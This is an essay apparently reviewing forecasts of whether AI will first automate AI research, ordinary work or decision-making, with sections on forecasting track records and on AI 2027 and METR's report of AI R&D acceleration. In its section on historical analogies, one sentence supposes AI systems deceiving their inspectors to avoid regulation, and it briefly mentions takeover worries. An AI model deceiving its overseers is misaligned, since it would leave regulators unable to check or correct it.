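*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons to expect AI research to be automated before most other work. The first AI workers may be expensive to run, so companies would use them where salaries are highest. An AI worker that cost $200,000 a year would save money by replacing a researcher paid $500,000, but not a clerk paid $50,000. Research also tolerates mistakes, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. Finally, AI companies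 know AI research well and face few rules about who must do it.

Even if AI took over software research and chip design on the same day, software should improve sooner. A new model takes about three months to train, while Davidson and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of AI chips takes about a year. If better software were enough for an intelligence explosion, they think it would most likely start in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If it also required better chips, countries such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands would have influence too. China and the Gulf states would matter more if it required many new factories.

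Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect nearly the opposite order. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that AI will take over a large share of ordinary jobs before science accelerates greatly. They begin by arguing that research accounts for only a small share of growth. American output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth, to private and public research. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

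These figures are better evidence about where AI will earn its money than about what it will do first. AI research employs relatively few people, so companies could automate it early without much direct effect on the economy. The estimate of a fifth may also be too low. About half the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and some of that equipment was worth buying only because of earlier research.

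Erdil and Barnett also argue that a researcher's job takes a wide range of skills. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others, such as preparing tissue samples, need abilities like physical skill or managing a long project. AI that could do all of this could do most other jobs too. The argument is persuasive for medicine but weaker for AI research, which people do mostly on computers.

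Erdil and Barnett's most serious objection is that AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas. Suppose thinking can replace experiments only as well as labour can replace machines in American factories, where one estimate puts the elasticity of substitution at 0.7. If the two inputs start out equally important, the CES formula implies that unlimited researchers with a fixed stock of computers would make progress only about five times as fast. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* also expects a limit, but because adding more AI agents to a problem leads to more repetition and waste. A fivefold speed-up would still be large, so AI research could be the first change even if its progress did not keep accelerating.

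### Slow spread, or an early change in how people decide

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect no sharp break. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which they have continued in a newsletter of the same name, they divide the path from invention to social effect into four stages. Developers improve a model, companies turn it into products, users learn when to rely on it, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and they assume that many of these limits lie outside AI, so better AI can't remove them. For example, air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. In a talk based on the essay and with the same title, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to come "over decades".

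The need for real-world testing also slows progress. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars and AI that books travel, which have to fail in real conditions before they can learn from their mistakes. Collecting that experience takes time, and many people don't want to be test subjects.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption is mixed. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. This supports the view that adoption is slow. But use rose sharply once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, which shows that a company can sometimes remove a barrier with one change to a product. Rewriting medical regulations or retraining a profession would be much harder.

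The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that there are strict speed limits. AI could also spread slowly through the economy while AI research speeds up, because an AI company can use its own models without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that building powerful AI has outside bottlenecks too, but they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

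Forethought's essay on the first type of transformative AI describes a fourth order, in which AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. For example, a newspaper might consult automated forecasts. The premise is that such tools need less ability than AI that can replace a whole worker. Companies can also build them into products people already use, as email providers did with spam filters. About a billion people used chatbots at least weekly by late 2025, according to the footnoted version of the essay.

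But wide use of these tools wouldn't guarantee better decisions, and they could mislead people on a large scale. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. If they are right, AI could still make good forecasts less expensive and more common, which would be a smaller change. Forethought is more confident that the order matters than that this order is correct.

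### Signs to look for by 2030

| First change | Premise | Sign by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | AI can do AI research well before most other jobs | AI progress accelerates while most office jobs hardly change |
| Ordinary work | Research takes nearly every human skill | Many office workers lose their jobs while AI companies still depend on human researchers |
| None; slow spread | The main limits lie outside AI | Models improve a lot, but jobs and productivity change gradually |
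| Information and decisions | Useful advisers need less ability than whole workers | Governments and firms rely on AI advice and make measurably better forecasts |

The most useful single observation would be whether AI does most AI research before or after ordinary office employment falls sharply. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests a threshold for the first event. It recommends that governments rethink their plans if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research, or if it can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. The report is an example of automated research, since language models wrote most of the text and people directed and checked it.

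If neither event has happened by 2030, slow spread will look only somewhat more plausible, because AI progress itself may have slowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a scenario in which this happens and AI systems in 2030 are useful assistants that still can't reliably learn new skills. That outcome wouldn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, which is that effects stay gradual even when models improve rapidly.

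The rival camps also have similar near-term expectations. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with three of the people who wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. In the essay, both sides expect the world in early 2029 to look basically as it did in 2025. They had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. They also agree that developing and deploying AI within a decade that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as the best people would refute the slow view.

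So far, the evidence from 2026 fits research first or slow spread better than ordinary work first. Use of coding agents rose sharply inside OpenAI this year, according to Willison (2026), a software developer citing the company's own account. In the wider economy, Kapoor and Narayanan, citing figures from the journalist Derek Thompson, reported in May that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. National averages can hide losses in smaller groups, such as young people looking for a first job.

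AI has sped up its own development much less than the boldest forecasts implied. According to an article on the website Second Thoughts, overall progress was about 65% as fast as AI 2027 predicted, but the boost to AI research was only 17% of what it predicted by then, both by the forecasters' own estimates. This agrees with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The evidence from coding is hard to classify because programming is both a large part of AI research and an ordinary office job.

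### The odds of a whole sequence

Suppose a sequence has four steps: AI takes over AI research, other science speeds up, factories build factories, and industry expands in space. If each step has an 80% chance, given that all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the full sequence is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

or 41%. The chance that it stops before the first step is 20%, and the chances that it stops after the first, second and third are 16%, 13% and 10%. The full sequence is therefore the likeliest single outcome, even though it will probably fail somewhere.

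People often give each step 80% by considering it separately, without asking how much the earlier steps would change their minds. Multiplying those numbers can be badly wrong if the steps have a shared cause. Suppose everything depends heavily on whether AI becomes as reliable as a skilled person, which has an 80% chance. If it does, each step has a 95% chance, and if it doesn't, each has only a 20% chance. Each step considered separately still has a chance of

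0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8

but the chance of all four is now

0.8 × 0.95⁴ + 0.2 × 0.2⁴ = 0.65

If the first step happens, that is good evidence that AI has become reliable, which raises the chance of the second from 80% to 91%. A shared cause also raises the chance that none of the four steps happens to about 8%, compared with 0.16% if they were independent. A war that cut off the supply of advanced chips could be such a cause, since it would delay AI research, robots and orbital data centres together.

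Shared causes also help explain why the order of two changes can be easier to predict than their dates. Suppose a forecaster expects robots to build most new factories three years after AI takes over AI research, and models the gap as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two years. The chance that the order is right is then about 93%, even if both dates could easily be off by ten years, because whatever delays the first change also delays the second. If the two dates instead varied independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten years, the chance would be only 58%.

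Between April and November 2025, three AI 2027 authors moved their median dates for AI that matches top human experts from 2028, 2031 and 2031 to 2030, 2035 and 2033. They didn't change the order, and still expected AI to automate AI research and then improve very quickly. But a forecast that stays the same may still rest on a mistaken assumption. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu disagree with them about the order and the date. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a podcast episode, they expect an economy that doubles every year or two, but not before about 2045 and without an intelligence explosion. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a financial interest in ordinary work being the most valuable thing to automate.

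### Preparing for one order or another

Forethought's essay recommends different preparations depending on which change comes first. If AI research takes off while the rest of the world is much as it is now, it makes sense to prepare ways to automate safety research and to slow development for a while. If ordinary work changes first, AGI will arrive when AI is already a major political issue, perhaps under quite different governments. If AI improves collective decisions first, ambitious international agreements become more realistic, so laying the groundwork for them now is worthwhile.

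The order already matters in hospital computer security. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers can skip the slow organisational adoption that delays AI's benefits. Suppose a new model can find weaknesses in hospital software, and a hospital takes 90 days to test and install repairs. If criminals get the model on the day of its release, the hospital is exposed for 90 days, or for 30 if its software suppliers got the model 60 days earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could give defenders such a head start. But they expect rivals, especially governments, to match the leading models within months, so hospitals would still need to make repairs faster.

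The AI Futures Project wants to choose the order of changes on a much larger scale. Its proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox describe a verified deal between the United States and China that would ban runaway intelligence explosions and allow about a decade for safety research. Economic growth would still be "roughly doubling every year" during the delay, so a large part of the industrial change would come before superintelligence.

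## How well long-range technology forecasts have done

Any plan that favors one order of changes over another relies on forecasts that reach years or decades ahead. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly affects history and nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow. The second premise is nearly a matter of logic, since anyone who could work out today what scientists will first discover in 2050 would already have made the discovery.

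Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated this with someone in the Stone Age who predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe one, and in doing so invents it.

Popper's argument applies only to the content of discoveries, so forecasters can still predict many other things. If battery costs have fallen steadily for decades, a forecaster can predict that they will halve in ten years without knowing what chemistry the batteries will use. Physical limits hold whatever people invent, so no future heat engine will exceed the maximum efficiency that Carnot's theory allows. Without knowing the answer to a question, a forecaster can also predict that someone will find it, as a biologist in 1950 could have done for the structure of DNA. Popper himself accepted predictions about what would follow under stated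 conditions.

Most forecasts of advanced AI are about dates and abilities, so Popper's argument doesn't apply to them. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) discusses the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 that the process leading to machines far cleverer than people could not yet be predicted but was "not important". That position is coherent, but a forecaster who can't describe the process needs another reason to believe in the result, such as a trend that has proved reliable. Popper's argument is a stronger objection to forecasts of the later revolutions in a chain, because what follows a burst of AI-driven science depends on what that science discovers.

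### Scoring old predictions

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Coefficient Giving describes the book as the product of five years' work at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good ones that had come true in time. The panel had eight members, according to the futurist Andy Hines's blog Hinesight.

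About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with no more than about half in any other field. Kahn and Wiener probably did well in computing because electronics was already improving steadily and they could extend the trend. The economist John Kay points out that we have no artificial moons to light cities and no undersea colonies. Someone who had projected the earlier pace of change forward from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics.

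Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory found a similar split in 2018, when they had experts assess forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, but those about gathering and processing information did much better than those about physical effects, such as the effects of new weapons. However, the experts had to judge some forecasts two years before the deadline.

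Long-range forecasts have done well mostly for technologies like software, so their record gives less support to forecasts of a sequence that starts with software and moves on to factories, energy and space. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Specialists did no better in their own fields than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. This makes a sequence of revolutions look even harder to forecast, because predicting that one revolution will lead to the next means predicting the effects of a technology.

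Science fiction writers have done about as well as professional futurists. In 2022 Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to collect predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein made outside their fiction, many of them decades ahead. Arb marked each one correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Excluding the ambiguous ones, Asimov and Clarke were right a little less than half the time, and Heinlein about a quarter.

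Most wrong forecasts are too optimistic, but some are too pessimistic. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko cites computers and mobile phones as technologies whose success surprised even some of their inventors and promoters.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine attributes of published forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter periods. An earlier study for the US Defense Department by one of the same researchers found that trend-based methods predicted the timing of events better than opinion did, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting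 Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

Short-range forecasts can fail too. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them itself. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed.

The best-designed long-range test comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and three colleagues (2023) checked probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose things that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where borders lie, to give the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage even in the short run. A forecaster's short-range record is therefore some guide to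 whether their long-range forecasts are worth hearing, at least on the same topic.

### Why a score of half is hard to interpret

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the literature on long-range forecasting in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and found it surprisingly uninformative. Old forecasts are often too vague to judge, and the facts needed to check a precise one can be hard to find. Few forecasters gave probabilities. Their forecasts can rarely be compared with those of a simple rival method, so it is hard to tell how difficult the predictions were. Many forecasters also had little incentive to be accurate, and those selling books may have had more reason to be exciting.

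The missing probabilities make a large difference. One common scoring rule, the Brier score, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares it, so lower scores are better. Suppose that Kahn and Wiener meant 85% by "very likely" and that 45 of their 100 forecasts came true. Their average score would be

0.45 × 0.15² + 0.55 × 0.85² = 0.41

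On this reading, Kahn and Wiener did worse than someone who gave every item a 50% chance, who would have scored 0.25. But most things that people can imagine inventing never appear, so getting 45 out of 100 right may also show real knowledge of technology. They seem to have known roughly what was possible, but to have been much too sure of it.

Who grades the forecasts also matters. Hinesight reports that Hines and his colleagues put their own accuracy at about 67%, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% of his predictions were exactly right and 3% were wrong. When Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade a later set of Kurzweil's predictions, for 2019, they marked more than half false.

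The US National Academies argue that a forecast can succeed without being accurate, and that its usefulness to decision-makers is a better test. That test is reasonable for a planner who wants to be ready for several futures, but the planner can't use it to tell whether a forecaster is good or just persuasive.

### Costs are easier to predict

Forecasts of falling costs have a much better record than forecasts of inventions. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues tested six formulas on the cost histories of 62 technologies. They went back to each past year, fitted every formula to the data available by then, and compared its predictions with later costs. The experience curve did best, and a simple trend over time came very close. The two formulas are

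cost = a·x^(−w)

cost = b·e^(−m·t)

where x is cumulative production, t is time, and the other letters are constants. If production grows at a steady rate g, then x is proportional to e^(g·t), and the first formula turns into the second with m = w·g. This is why the data can hardly distinguish them.

The choice of formula would matter a great deal if robots started building robots. Suppose each doubling of production cuts the cost of a robot by 20%, which makes w about 0.32. If production grows by 35% a year, costs fall by about 9% a year under both formulas. If production then starts doubling every year, costs fall by about 20% a year under the experience curve but still by 9% under the time trend. Few technologies have gone through such a change, so the historical tests can't show which formula to trust. *Futurism's Track Record* recommends basing forecasts on trends in many of the inputs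 to innovation as well as on time, which is sensible but requires forecasting each input.

Farmer and François Lafond went further in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), where they used 53 technologies to work out how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be. They assume that the logarithm of cost falls by a fixed amount each year, plus or minus a random shock. In the simplest version, where each year's shock is independent, a forecast τ years ahead has an error with variance

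K²·(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and m is now the number of past yearly changes used to measure the trend. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from measuring the trend slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year of extrapolation. The table gives an example for a product that costs 100 today, with costs falling by about 10% a year, K at 0.15 and 30 years of data.

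| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 67 to 122 |
| 5 | 61 | 30 to 123 |
| 10 | 37 | 13 to 108 |
| 20 | 14 | 2.5 to 74 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.5 to 49 |

Even with 30 years of fairly regular data, the product could plausibly cost more in ten years than it does today. For a forecast 30 years ahead, the top of the range is nearly a hundred times the bottom. In real data, good years tend to follow good years, which widens the ranges further. But the ranges are realistic, in that Farmer and Lafond's errors on past data were about as large as the full version of their formula predicted.

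These methods can also beat experts. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared older forecasts of energy costs with actual costs in 2019. The ranges from trend-based models contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Both sets of forecasts generally underestimated how fast costs would fall, and the official forecasts of solar power were also too pessimistic.

The tests are biased because a technology has a cost history only after years of production. They exclude inventions that never left the laboratory, so applying the method to fusion or atomic-scale machines would be risky.

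An experience curve also predicts only the quantity it measures. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams ignored this limit in the 1900s. He started from the rate at which coal output doubled, extended the pattern to technology and then to thought, and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. That year came and the forecast was wrong, as with von Foerster's population curve, but the coal trend would have been poor evidence about thought even if it had continued.

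### How to use a historical analogy

When no long series of data exists, people tend to forecast by analogy. An analogy is more useful if the forecaster names the mechanism the two cases share, chooses the past cases before looking at how they turned out, and counts failures as well as successes. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) is a good example to test against these criteria. It compares AI with nuclear weapons, the Industrial Revolution and computing, and lists seven great disruptions: writing, printing, the Black Death, the exchange of people, crops and diseases after Columbus, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. Makrehchi argues that societies eventually absorbed all seven into new institutions, and so will probably absorb most of AI's effects too.

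The mechanism seems to be that people notice harm and change the rules, which took decades in most of these cases. Makrehchi admits that AI spreads much faster than nuclear technology and that treaties may be too slow for it. The comparison would be weaker still if AI could deceive its inspectors, since looms and printing presses had no way to avoid regulation.

The choice of cases is also open to question. Two of the seven aren't technologies, and Makrehchi chose them because they came closest to a complete break in history. Someone worried about AI takeover might instead list every meeting between a society and a much more powerful one, and get a far gloomier result.

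Counting failures changes the result most. Makrehchi says that states and markets absorbed the exchange after 1492. Spain did, but the Aztec and Inca states did not survive, and disease and conquest killed most of the people of the Americas. Any list of this kind would also omit a disruption that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Even seven real successes would be weak evidence. If each disruption had carried a 10% chance of permanent disaster, the world would still have had about an even chance of avoiding it all seven times (0.9⁷ = 0.48).

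The analogy does support the modest claim that institutions usually adapt if they get enough time. Makrehchi draws a similar conclusion but makes an exception for AI's most extreme risks.

### AI 2027 as a live test

Few people have forecast a whole sequence of changes with dates. One example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). Its scenario begins with clumsy AI assistants in 2025. AI then takes over coding and reaches superintelligence during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, people in the scenario start settling space around 2030.

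When the scenario was published, the forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later because AGI could arrive much later than 2027 but not much earlier. A scenario set in the most likely year will therefore look too fast more often than not, even if the full forecast was right.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and an update in August compare the scenario with events.

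| Subject | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Chinese government merges the country's AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
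| Leading company secure against criminal gangs and insiders | By mid-2026 | Probably not |

In the February grading, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, but that figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, so the AI Futures Project averaged by category to keep them from dominating the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

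By August the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90%. Some of that rise may have come from the AI Futures Project no longer grading older predictions, including the coding score that the scenario missed badly. The largest error was now in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though the forecasters suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

One of the forecasters explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that the much lower figure of 17% for the boost to AI research refers to the pace of change, not the size of the boost. It was low mainly because the forecasters had revised their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers at the start.

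Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a 2025 survey in which other forecasters made errors in both directions. They expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenues by a factor of about two.

Until November 2026, the evidence suggested that AI had sped up its own development much less than the scenario implied, but a new report has put that in doubt. METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training computing power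 didn't cause it.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use METR's rough guess that about 80% of the extra speed comes from AI. On that guess, AI's contribution alone would raise the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old pace, five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

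The new figure warrants caution. It describes one company, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic staff who used the best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were true and people were the only limit, the research equation with λ at 0.75 would imply progress more than six times as fast (12^0.75), not twice. Either the staff overestimate the help they get, or something else, such as computing power for experiments, also limits progress. The two figures also cover different times, since the best model arrived only towards the end of the period that METR measured.

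Lifland and colleagues all now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows down, AI will probably make human researchers unnecessary at an AI company sometime in 2027. Their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their main model gives February 2027, but only after they discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining futures had been very unlikely under the model three months earlier, so I trust the February date least.

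The group's dates have moved a long way in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the original scenario had. Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had argued in 2025 for slower progress, observes that AI 2027's forecasters moved towards its view that year and then quickly moved back. Dates that change by years within months are too unstable for anyone to rely on heavily in planning, though forecasters should revise them when evidence arrives.

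Since August the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as technology allows. That makes them clearer, but a technology's late arrival will no longer count as a forecasting error if companies or governments slow down. So far, only the forecasts for the first steps in the sequence have been tested. Success in predicting automated coding would be weak evidence that the forecasts about robots or space are right.

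Ege Erdil, who expects ordinary work to change before AI research takes off, debated Kokotajlo in November. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50%, such an explosion is 2.5 times as likely under his forecast as under Erdil's. The chance that it doesn't happen is 1.6 times as high under Erdil's forecast (0.8/0.5). Neither outcome would settle which of them is the better forecaster. Erdil's shorter-term predictions may be more informative. By next year, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

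### What the expert surveys ask

Larger groups give later dates, partly because they answer different questions. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2023. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, as well as superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

| | AI Impacts, 2023 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 |
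|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 2,778 published AI researchers | Expert panel and superforecasters |
| Milestone | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Median date | 2047 | 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 |

The similar dates are partly a coincidence. AI Impacts' milestone includes physical tasks, so it should be harder to reach. The institute's dates are also conditional on the milestone arriving by 2100, and its experts' median probability of that was 80%. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8), some time after 2050.

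Question wording can matter more than either difference. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task, and others when they would be able to do every occupation. The median answer was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The answers are also unstable, since the median for tasks had been 2060 in the previous year's survey.

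Both groups answered before METR's November report, and the institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Even so, 2050 may not be too late for its milestone, because an expert can underestimate how fast AI improves at most tasks and still be right about when it masters the last one.
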